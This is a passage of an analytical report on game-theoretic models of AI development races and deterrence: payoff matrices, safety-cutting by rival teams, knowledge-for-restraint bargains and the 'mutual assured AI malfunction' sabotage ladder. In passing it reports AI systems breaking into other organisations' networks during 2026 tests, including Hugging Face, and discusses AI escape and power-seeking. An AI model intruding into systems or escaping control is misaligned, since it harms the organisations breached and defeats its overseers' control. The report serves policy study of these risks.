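A single set of payoffs can produce nearly all these results. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses such a set to calculate how much monitoring a pause in AI development would need. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding a disaster, multiplied by what the country would then have, minus its costs.

Survival is worth 1 and control over the technology is worth 4. The countries share control equally unless one races alone, in which case the racer gets all of it. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of disaster is 0.1 if nobody races, 0.2 if one country races and 0.4 if both do. The payoffs are then:

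C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma because T is larger than C and R is larger than S. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values chosen for survival and control. They are useful mainly because it is easy to change one and see how the result changes. The variations below were calculated for this report using Gan's formulas and do not come from the paper.

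First, if one racing country creates the same 0.4 chance of disaster as two, T falls to 2.2 and S to 0.4, while C and R stay the same. C is now larger than T, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, the same change that Abraham and colleagues describe.

Under the same assumption, changing the value of survival, Y, affects the country's incentives only if the rival pauses. If the rival races, the chance of disaster is 0.4 whatever the country does, so R minus S is 0.6 whether Y is 1 or 1,000. This is Tan's result. If the rival pauses, racing would raise the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.4. C minus T is 0.3 × Y, so the reason to pause grows as survival becomes more valuable. Both sides in the disagreement are right, because one considers a rival that races and the other considers a rival that pauses.

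The size of the danger also affects how much a country needs to trust its rival before pausing. It gains 0.3 × Y by pausing if its rival pauses, and loses 0.6 by pausing if its rival races. With Y at 1, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 67 per cent likely to pause. With Y at 10, 17 per cent is enough, and with Y at 100, about 2 per cent. A larger potential disaster can therefore make a country much more willing to pause, unless it is certain that its rival will race.

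The final case uses Gan's original probabilities, in which a second racer adds to the danger, but raises the value of survival to 10. C (10.6) is then higher than T (10.4), and S (7.8) is higher than R (6.4), so pausing is best whatever the rival does. If the rival races, a country that stays out keeps the chance of disaster at 0.2 instead of 0.4, which at this value of survival is worth more than a share of control.

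At an intermediate value of survival, such as 5, each country does best to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each country has a reason to convince the other that it will not pause.

| | C | T | R | S | A country's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
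| Gan's example | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| One racer as dangerous as two | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Do the same as the rival |
| Original probabilities, survival worth 5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| Original probabilities, survival worth 10 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

### Which facts matter

In each comparison, the value of survival matters only to the extent that the country's own racing adds to the danger. Governments would therefore need to know how much danger the first racer adds and how much the second adds, as well as how terrible a disaster would be.

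Whether a shared danger makes rivals hold back depends on what would cause the disaster. If the cause is the first finished superintelligence, as most of these models assume, a second racer adds little danger directly, though it may push the first to take less care. If the cause is accidents during development, each programme adds its own risk, just as each country's nuclear tests added to the fallout. If two programmes each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent, close to Gan's figure of 40 per cent. The AI systems that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during separate tests by different companies, so each company would have prevented its own break-ins by not running its tests.

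Development accidents therefore give a country a reason to stop alone that Tan leaves out. The LessWrong essay's author reached a similar conclusion in a comment, saying that if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, pausing can be best whatever the rival does. But this reason may be too weak to stop a race. In Gan's example, a country prefers to pause in both cases only if survival is worth more than 8, twice the value of control.

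Other racers can further weaken the incentive to hold back. Suppose a third country keeps racing and the chance of disaster stays at 0.4 whatever the first two do. If nothing else changes, C falls to 1.6 while T is 2.2, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The value of survival now cancels out of both comparisons, so a pause by two countries is unstable however large the disaster would be. An agreement therefore has to include every country whose programme could cause the disaster on its own.

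Whether rivals hold back depends as much on the value of winning as on the danger. If the loser would still benefit from the technology, or could soon copy it, there is less to gain from racing, and a smaller danger is enough to make restraint stable. If the winner could dominate everyone else, the danger has to be much greater. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI, and estimates of the danger are also uncertain. Governments act on their beliefs about both, and those beliefs can differ, so one government may see an assurance game where another sees a prisoner's dilemma.

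### Would a smaller disaster change behaviour?

Tan doubts that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, would frighten governments into cooperating, as some people expect. It might convince both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but in his model the severity of a catastrophe cancels out, so this wouldn't slow the race. If each country also thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the warning could speed up the race. He thinks it would help only if it led governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing.

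Roussel and colleagues expect a shared danger to make rivals hold back, because in their model a pause becomes attractive once governments think a loss of control would be harmful enough. They argue that this fear is growing. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and 61 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI threatened humanity's future. The same year, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England.

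This evidence is rather weak. Most of it comes from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A government also gives up much less by signing a declaration than by stopping a programme. The prediction holds only if other things stay the same, but governments may have come to value winning more while also coming to fear losing control.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that a small accident might also anger the public enough to delay the country that was racing, so that accelerating no longer improved its chance of coming first. This could happen even if governments did not fear a catastrophe. An accident that mainly hurts the country responsible also works a little like Tan's liability, because its rival does not suffer the same harm.

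The game also depends on what governments learn from the accident. If they conclude that one racing country is as dangerous as two, Gan's prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If they learn that two racers carry a risk of 0.6 rather than 0.4, R falls to 0.4, below S, and the game becomes chicken. If they raise all three probabilities by 0.1, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. These figures are again this report's own calculations.

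The few real cases fit parts of both views. The break-ins of 2026 did not lead the United States and China to agree to slow down, which is closer to what Tan would expect, although the harm was small and governments had only a few months to respond. Castle Bravo did not stop nuclear testing either, but fallout later helped bring about the 1963 ban. The superpowers gave up less under that ban because they could still test underground.

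## How much safety do racing states give up?

Models in which countries choose only between racing and pausing leave out how careful a racing country decides to be. The effort it puts into precautions could have gone into getting ahead, which is known as the safety-performance trade-off. In models of this trade-off, hostile rivals can give up most of their safety even though a disaster would hurt them all. Knowing more about each other sometimes makes them even less careful.

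### A race in which care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between zero and some maximum. It chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. The team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety

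Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on "enmity". At enmity 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

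By cutting its safety a little, a team becomes more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance when

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. More rivals reduce safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. More enmity also reduces safety because winning matters more. A higher maximum capability increases safety because teams differ more in capability and cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

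The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Two teams with enmity 1 both choose complete safety if neither knows its own or the other's capability. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, so weak teams take the most risk. If each knows both capabilities, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

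Adding rivals can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and the maximum capability is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. In this case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### When does openness help?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a similar model of two states but adds luck. Performance is again capability minus safety, but the state that performs better is more likely to win and can still lose. The greater the decisiveness, the more a performance lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and an 88 per cent chance if it is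 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. If luck mostly decides the winner, a state gains little by dropping them.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, because the leader can be careful with little risk of losing and the laggard has little hope of catching up. If they are close, they cut safety sharply, because a small advantage could decide the race. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, or how much a performance lead raises a state's chance of winning. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous above that. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

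A race is safest when neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, but governments usually have some idea of what they can do. When they do, openness is safer early on, while nobody knows which approach will work, and secrecy may be safer near the end of a close race between enemies.

Openness about capability can add little or much danger to a race. If the better performer always won, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas would put the chance of disaster in Emery-Xu and colleagues' example at about 49 per cent, whether information was private or public. But with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 10, the chance would be about 1 per cent with private information and 10 per cent with public. When capability matters this much, a secret race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, while an open race is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability. This is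 a problem for arms control, because inspectors checking an agreement may also reveal how close the rivals are.

In both models, each side chooses its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder for both to hold back. Openness may therefore help rivals that are trying to restrain each other, even if it would make them less careful in an all-out race.

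Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race that is closer to the problem of development accidents, in which both sides run risky tests along the way and the loser's precautions matter too. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its capability, each takes up to 45 per cent fewer precautions than if only the winner's counted. This is because a state's own precautions matter less if it wins, and if it loses, it has little reason to want the rival's project to succeed.

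This result depends on averaging the two states' precautions. If each state's tests added a separate danger, as nuclear tests did, then by the same reasoning each state would be slightly more careful. The total danger could still be higher, because there would be two sources of accidents instead of one.

### When a laggard gambles

A state that is behind can wait until it understands a technology better, or deploy it before it is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this choice with two countries that learn about a technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A country that fully understands the technology can deploy it without an accident.

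A country that is behind may only be able to build a crude version of the technology, which it does not yet understand well. It deploys this version if enmity is high and the version still has a fair chance of winning. Both conditions are necessary because a country has no reason to gamble if it can live with its rival's victory or if its technology has no chance of winning.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous rival is therefore a hostile laggard still within reach of the leader. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better, so the danger may fall. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead find that close races are the dangerous ones when information is public. The results differ partly because countries in the first model can wait and learn, which gives two equal rivals a reason to be patient.

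They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version a country can build has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both countries can hold back until the laggard catches up or one of them fully understands the technology. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy their most powerful version immediately. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each use safer but lead both countries to take a risk they had been avoiding. At higher enmity, safety research is more likely to help, because the countries are more likely to deploy the technology anyway.

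An experiment with human players gives some evidence that laggards take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

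The evidence that falling behind matters is fairly weak. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and the experimenters looked at it only after their planned test. That test was whether a higher risk made people more careful, and it found no difference between a maximum risk of 60 per cent and one of 90 per cent. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment does not show how people behave when an accident would hurt both sides.

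### Knowledge in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, another draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that a leader could persuade a laggard to give up its own research by offering to share some discoveries in return. They name the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building weapons. The leader would share useful technology rather than a safety device like the coded locks that some nuclear powers shared.

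In their model, each discovery brings an immediate benefit, and one will eventually produce "transformative AI", which gives the first country to reach it a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both countries. Under the bargain, the leader shares one older discovery for every new one it makes, so its lead stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without it, which is usually to race.

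The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader knows it will reach transformative AI first. Fewer accidents also happen, because only the leader does research and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tried.

In Stafford and Trager's worked example, the bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. These numbers depend on the assumptions. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less harmful, the bargain failed at every gap, because the leader didn't fear a race enough to keep sharing.

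Under other assumptions, the gap has no upper limit. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop without being offered anything. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will keep sharing even with a distant laggard, to prevent the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

Paying the laggard not to race can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. While the laggard takes the money and does no research, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will race before it falls too far behind. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race.

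The laggard might also take the knowledge and continue its research in secret. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if the leader cannot see this research, as long as the laggard has little to gain by cheating. This is the case when transformative AI is far off, or when accidents are likely enough or damaging enough.

Their historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Many of these countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

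The treaty is better evidence for the general idea than for the exact bargain. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also discouraged countries from building weapons, and that one historian doubts the United States saw civilian help as a reward for restraint. Some studies find that countries that received such help were more likely to seek the bomb. The same could happen with AI, since a laggard that stopped its research in exchange for knowledge would be closer to transformative AI if it later resumed.

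### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project, the American project to build the first atomic bomb, is a test of these models. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their work on nuclear fission. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was soon spending heavily. The project's total cost reached 0.4 per cent of the country's annual output by 1944.

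Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive, and argue that the project gave up safety as a result. The timing fits their argument, but they offer little direct evidence about the project's precautions. Scientists who hide their results may still work carefully, and a larger budget can pay for safety as well as speed.

The Americans hurried partly because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. They did not know how far the German programme had got, so this was a race with private information and high enmity. In 1947 Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

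Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, write that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July, though some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If fear of Germany had been the only reason for taking risks, the project should have become more careful as that fear faded. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals left would choose complete safety.

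The test therefore only partly fits the models. Fear of a rival helped start the race, but the end of that rivalry did not stop the project or delay it for more safety work. The United States was still at war with Japan, which gave it another reason to hurry. A project of that size may also have been hard to slow down once so many people were working to finish it. These papers do not show how much each reason mattered.

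A similar mistake encouraged the American missile programme. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had about 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. As with the bomb, the programme continued after the mistake was corrected, and the United States had built more than a thousand missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show that a state takes more risks when it thinks it is behind, but a state can build more missiles without making each one less safe.

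### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker with an honest view of its rival. But people inside a government may have reasons to exaggerate a rival's progress. For example, an air force that wants more missiles benefits from a high estimate of the enemy's arsenal. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn of losing ground to competitors. They add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

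Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do, and they find that a democracy reduces its own safety when it races against a careless autocracy. But a democracy can also be careless with people who have no vote, as the United States was with the Marshall Islanders.

Frontier AI companies also compete with others in their own country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in the last stage of a race to AI that surpasses human experts. When they compete, this stage takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they all followed a common speed limit, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent. If they instead kept racing but all raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall only to 54 per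 cent.

Gan chose these figures to illustrate the model, not to estimate the real danger, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. Still, the figures show how a government could require much more safety work without removing most of the risk. One company slowing down alone would also achieve much less than a common limit.

Openness works differently in Gan's model because companies publish their discoveries, not just their progress. If every company published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common limit. Real companies keep some research private, though, and published findings would also help foreign rivals.

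All these models assume that the racers know how much danger remains at a given level of care, but the designers of Castle Bravo did not know this. A government that underestimates the danger will take more risk than it intended, even if it weighs safety against speed exactly as the models describe.

Most of the models also assume that precautions only slow a programme down, but an accident can delay it too, as happened after the Baneberry leak in 1970 and at OpenAI in 2026. If such delays are likely, even a government that cares only about winning has a reason to be careful.

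## What does accident risk do to deterrence?

A government racing its rivals to develop a technology may neglect safety even though an accident would hurt its own country. The rivals could try to restrain it with threats, as nuclear powers restrain each other. Accident risk weakens some of these threats, but a state can also use the risk as a threat. Fear of an accident can also give a rival a reason to attack.

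### Can a state punish an accident?

As Danzig pointed out, deterrence does not prevent accidents, since nobody chooses them. A threat can only influence earlier decisions, such as whether to run a test or how much to spend on containing it.

But the threatened penalty has to matter to a government that has already accepted the risk of an accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. By its account, Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A government willing to take the larger risk with its own country would hardly stop because a rival promised to punish it afterwards.

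Punishment could also make accidents harder to deal with. The Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak when it faced mainly diplomatic penalties, and a threat of military retaliation would have given it even more reason to hide it. When a germ is spreading, other countries need the responsible laboratory's records and samples more than they need to retaliate.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

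A country can use a risk that nobody fully controls as a threat. A nuclear power can't easily threaten all-out war over a limited provocation, because the war would destroy it too and the other side knows this. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a way around this problem, the "threat that leaves something to chance". The country does something that raises the risk of a war neither side can be sure of preventing, rather than threatening to start one.

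His simplest example is two people in a boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it really might tip over, the other has a good reason to row.

Schelling's ideal version was a box containing a roulette wheel that spins every day, each time with a small, known chance of setting off total war. The owner cannot stop it until the enemy meets his demands. The enemy only has to believe that the box works, not that anyone would choose war. The daily chance has to be small because both sides are in danger from the moment the box starts. A risk of 1 per cent a week adds up to about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year, so the enemy must be able to comply quickly.

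In a real crisis, false alarms, mechanical failures, panic and misunderstandings can start a war that neither side intends. Schelling therefore compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite trying not to and drag down the enemy roped to him. Getting through one crisis without war does not show that the risk was small.

A dangerous development programme could, in principle, work the same way. Suppose a country keeps testing an AI system that might escape, and tells its rival that it will stop once the rival lifts its export controls. Both countries are in danger, and the rival can end the danger by giving way. The threat could work even if nobody believes that the country would cause a disaster on purpose.

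But such a programme would be a poor substitute for Schelling's box. The government could stop its tests at any time, so the rival might wait for it to back down. Nobody knows the odds of an AI system escaping, and a rival that thought they were tiny would ignore the threat. The rival would also have to believe the government's promise to stop. The government is running the programme because it wants the technology, so it might take the concession and keep testing.

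Still, a programme could put pressure on a rival as a by-product of actions a government took for other reasons. Schelling thought this kind of threat could exist whether or not the government realised it. Fear of an accident might lead the rival to negotiate, but the rival could also try to destroy the programme. In Schelling's nuclear crises, an attack would start the war that both sides feared, whereas an attack on a laboratory or a data centre might remove the danger.

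### The missing second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after suffering an attack. Tan uses a simple formula to compare this with his AI race. Suppose that a country which does not attack stays at peace and neither gains nor loses anything. A first strike then pays only if victory is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p

Here I is the cost of acting, p is the chance of disarming the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. If I is 1 and p is 0.5, victory must be worth more than 12 to justify a strike when D is 10, and more than 102 when D is 100. Submarines and well-protected missiles lower p. If p is 0.1, the thresholds rise to 100 and 910.

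In Tan's AI race, where the country that comes second gets nothing, the size of the disaster cancels out. A country prefers to deploy first if the AI is worth more than I ÷ p, where p is now the chance that the AI is safe. With the same numbers, the results are:

| Damage (D) | A nuclear first strike pays if victory is worth more than | Deploying first beats coming second if the AI is worth more than |
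|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |

In the nuclear case, the damage comes from retaliation, which a country can avoid by not attacking, but in the AI race an unsafe system harms both countries, whichever deploys it. If the system is safe, Tan expects the winner to dominate the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even after losing an AI race. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon similarly expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If they are right, winning is worth less than Tan assumes. But nuclear weapons would not help against an AI that nobody controlled.

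The nuclear case is also less reassuring than Tan's formula suggests, because the formula assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose a country is certain that its enemy will strike if it doesn't, and that being struck would do it damage D. Striking first is then better whenever V is greater than I ÷ p − D, so greater damage makes a first strike more attractive.

Schelling compared this situation to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether small fears on each side could reinforce each other until both attacked. In the first model he tried, these fears either added nothing to the original chance of attack or made an attack certain.

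### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A country that can't retaliate after losing an AI race may want to act before the race is over. Tan's comparison leaves out the option of disabling the rival's project. If the country has that option, the size of the possible disaster matters again. Suppose the rival's AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Stopping the project prevents an expected loss of 3 units if the disaster would cause a loss of 10, and 30 units if it would cause a loss of 100. The danger of a disaster can therefore be a strong reason to attack the project, even if it doesn't slow the race.

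This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes to stop a rival from becoming too dangerous later. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded a company that supplies data for training AI, note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect governments to think about AI in the same way.

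Hendrycks and colleagues call their theory "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear standoff. A country that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate them all. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project either way. Since every country can foresee this, none should make an all-out attempt to get superintelligence first. They think the great powers are already in this situation, which doesn't require a treaty.

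They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

- Espionage comes first, because a country has to know what a rival is building. Breaking into a company's messaging system or its employees' phones may be enough.
- In covert sabotage, hackers or insiders secretly damage the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
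- Physical attacks destroy data centres or the power stations that supply them. Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary.
- The last step is wider conflict, in which a country attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Some argue that no country could fully protect a large project. Building a data centre underground would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. Cooling it would be difficult, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers, disloyal staff and sabotage during construction.

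Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless think that MAIM has to be maintained. Governments should agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and agree not to fortify their projects, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. The threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to accept inspections, which could show that a data centre was only running everyday services. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that governments will use the standoff to develop ways of checking on each other, rather than let it last for decades.

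MAIM avoids the difficulty of punishing an accident because rivals threaten to sabotage a dangerous project if a government decides to go ahead with it. But it gives a government that goes ahead anyway little reason to be careful. A project that succeeded safely would still threaten rivals, so better precautions would not protect it from sabotage. Sabotage might even cause an accident if someone secretly damaged a powerful model and its developers then relied on safety tests done before the damage.

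### Red lines, visibility and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the others. Some of their points build on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary on MAIM by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND.

One missing condition for deterrence is a clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival may not consider any single step worth a war. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader writing as a MAIM co-author proposed forbidding countries to have thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. The commenter expected such an effort to take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. This line is clearer than a ban on "dangerous" AI, but companies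 could still hand over research to AI gradually, and rivals would have to judge when the remaining human researchers no longer made a meaningful contribution.

Rivals would also have to see the research. Satellites can show a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. A country might hide a project or spread it over many sites. Even if outsiders can see a project, they may not be able to tell how capable its AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spying and, later, inspections. Spies can learn a great deal, but even a developer can be slow to understand its own AI. In 2026, OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

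Sabotage also might not work, because a country can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and it may have copies of the model. In another comment defending MAIM, also written in an author's voice, the commenter conceded that future projects might be more dispersed or better protected. The commenter wanted countries to keep them vulnerable deliberately, for example by agreeing to concentrate their computers in a few places. This makes MAIM less automatic than the original paper suggests, because rivals would have to cooperate to maintain the threat.

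The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, so their threat of sabotage would not deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that an agreed escalation ladder and a wide choice of cyberattacks would keep a conflict limited. That might work for the lower steps, but each government would still have to trust the other to stop there.

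Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. They cite a working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack, because the United States risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. MAIM may therefore deter very little until late in a race, when governments have the least time to think.

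A later essay defending MAIM, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argues that countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. The first claim is plausible, but it does not show that the result would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable they would be.

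Other RAND researchers propose making countries less afraid of losing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry and calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of keeping data centres vulnerable. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough or attack has less reason to strike first. But resilience against attack would make it harder for outsiders to stop a project that had gone out of control.

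### Why such deterrence may be temporary

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think threats of sabotage could slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently. Sabotage works best against large data centres, but researchers would keep finding more efficient methods and better chips, and learn to train a model across many small sites. Eventually a country could pass the limit those threats had imposed without a data centre large enough to be a good target.

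Better security could make the standoff more dangerous before then. A government that expects sabotage will guard its projects more closely and may use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left, and a country might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful model there.

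Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider whether the standoff would make AI itself more dangerous. Countries might train their systems to watch, resist and outmanoeuvre a rival, which could encourage an AI to seek power. But a slower race would leave more time for safety research. The two authors cannot say which effect would be larger, or whether deterrence carries a greater risk of nuclear war than an unrestrained race. They think deterrence is worth studying, mainly as a way to gain time if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead seemed close.

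### Accident or attack?

An AI broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, and the company took days to learn whose it was. A defence ministry that found a similar intruder in its networks during a crisis might not wait that long before responding. Russian radar crews could track the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 until it was clearly not heading for Russia, but a program moving through a network has no flight path to show where it is heading.

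Wildeford and Delaney expect attribution to get harder. An advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and a group of AI systems acting on their own might have no clear operator. A government that had already prepared for sabotage would be especially likely to see an escaped system as an enemy weapon.

The opposite mistake is to take an attack for an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage of covert sabotage. Training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so a saboteur can ruin one and leave few signs. But a developer that blames bad luck will try again. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it can't deter a developer that doesn't know it happened. It also conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' wish for an escalation ladder clear enough that nobody misreads it.

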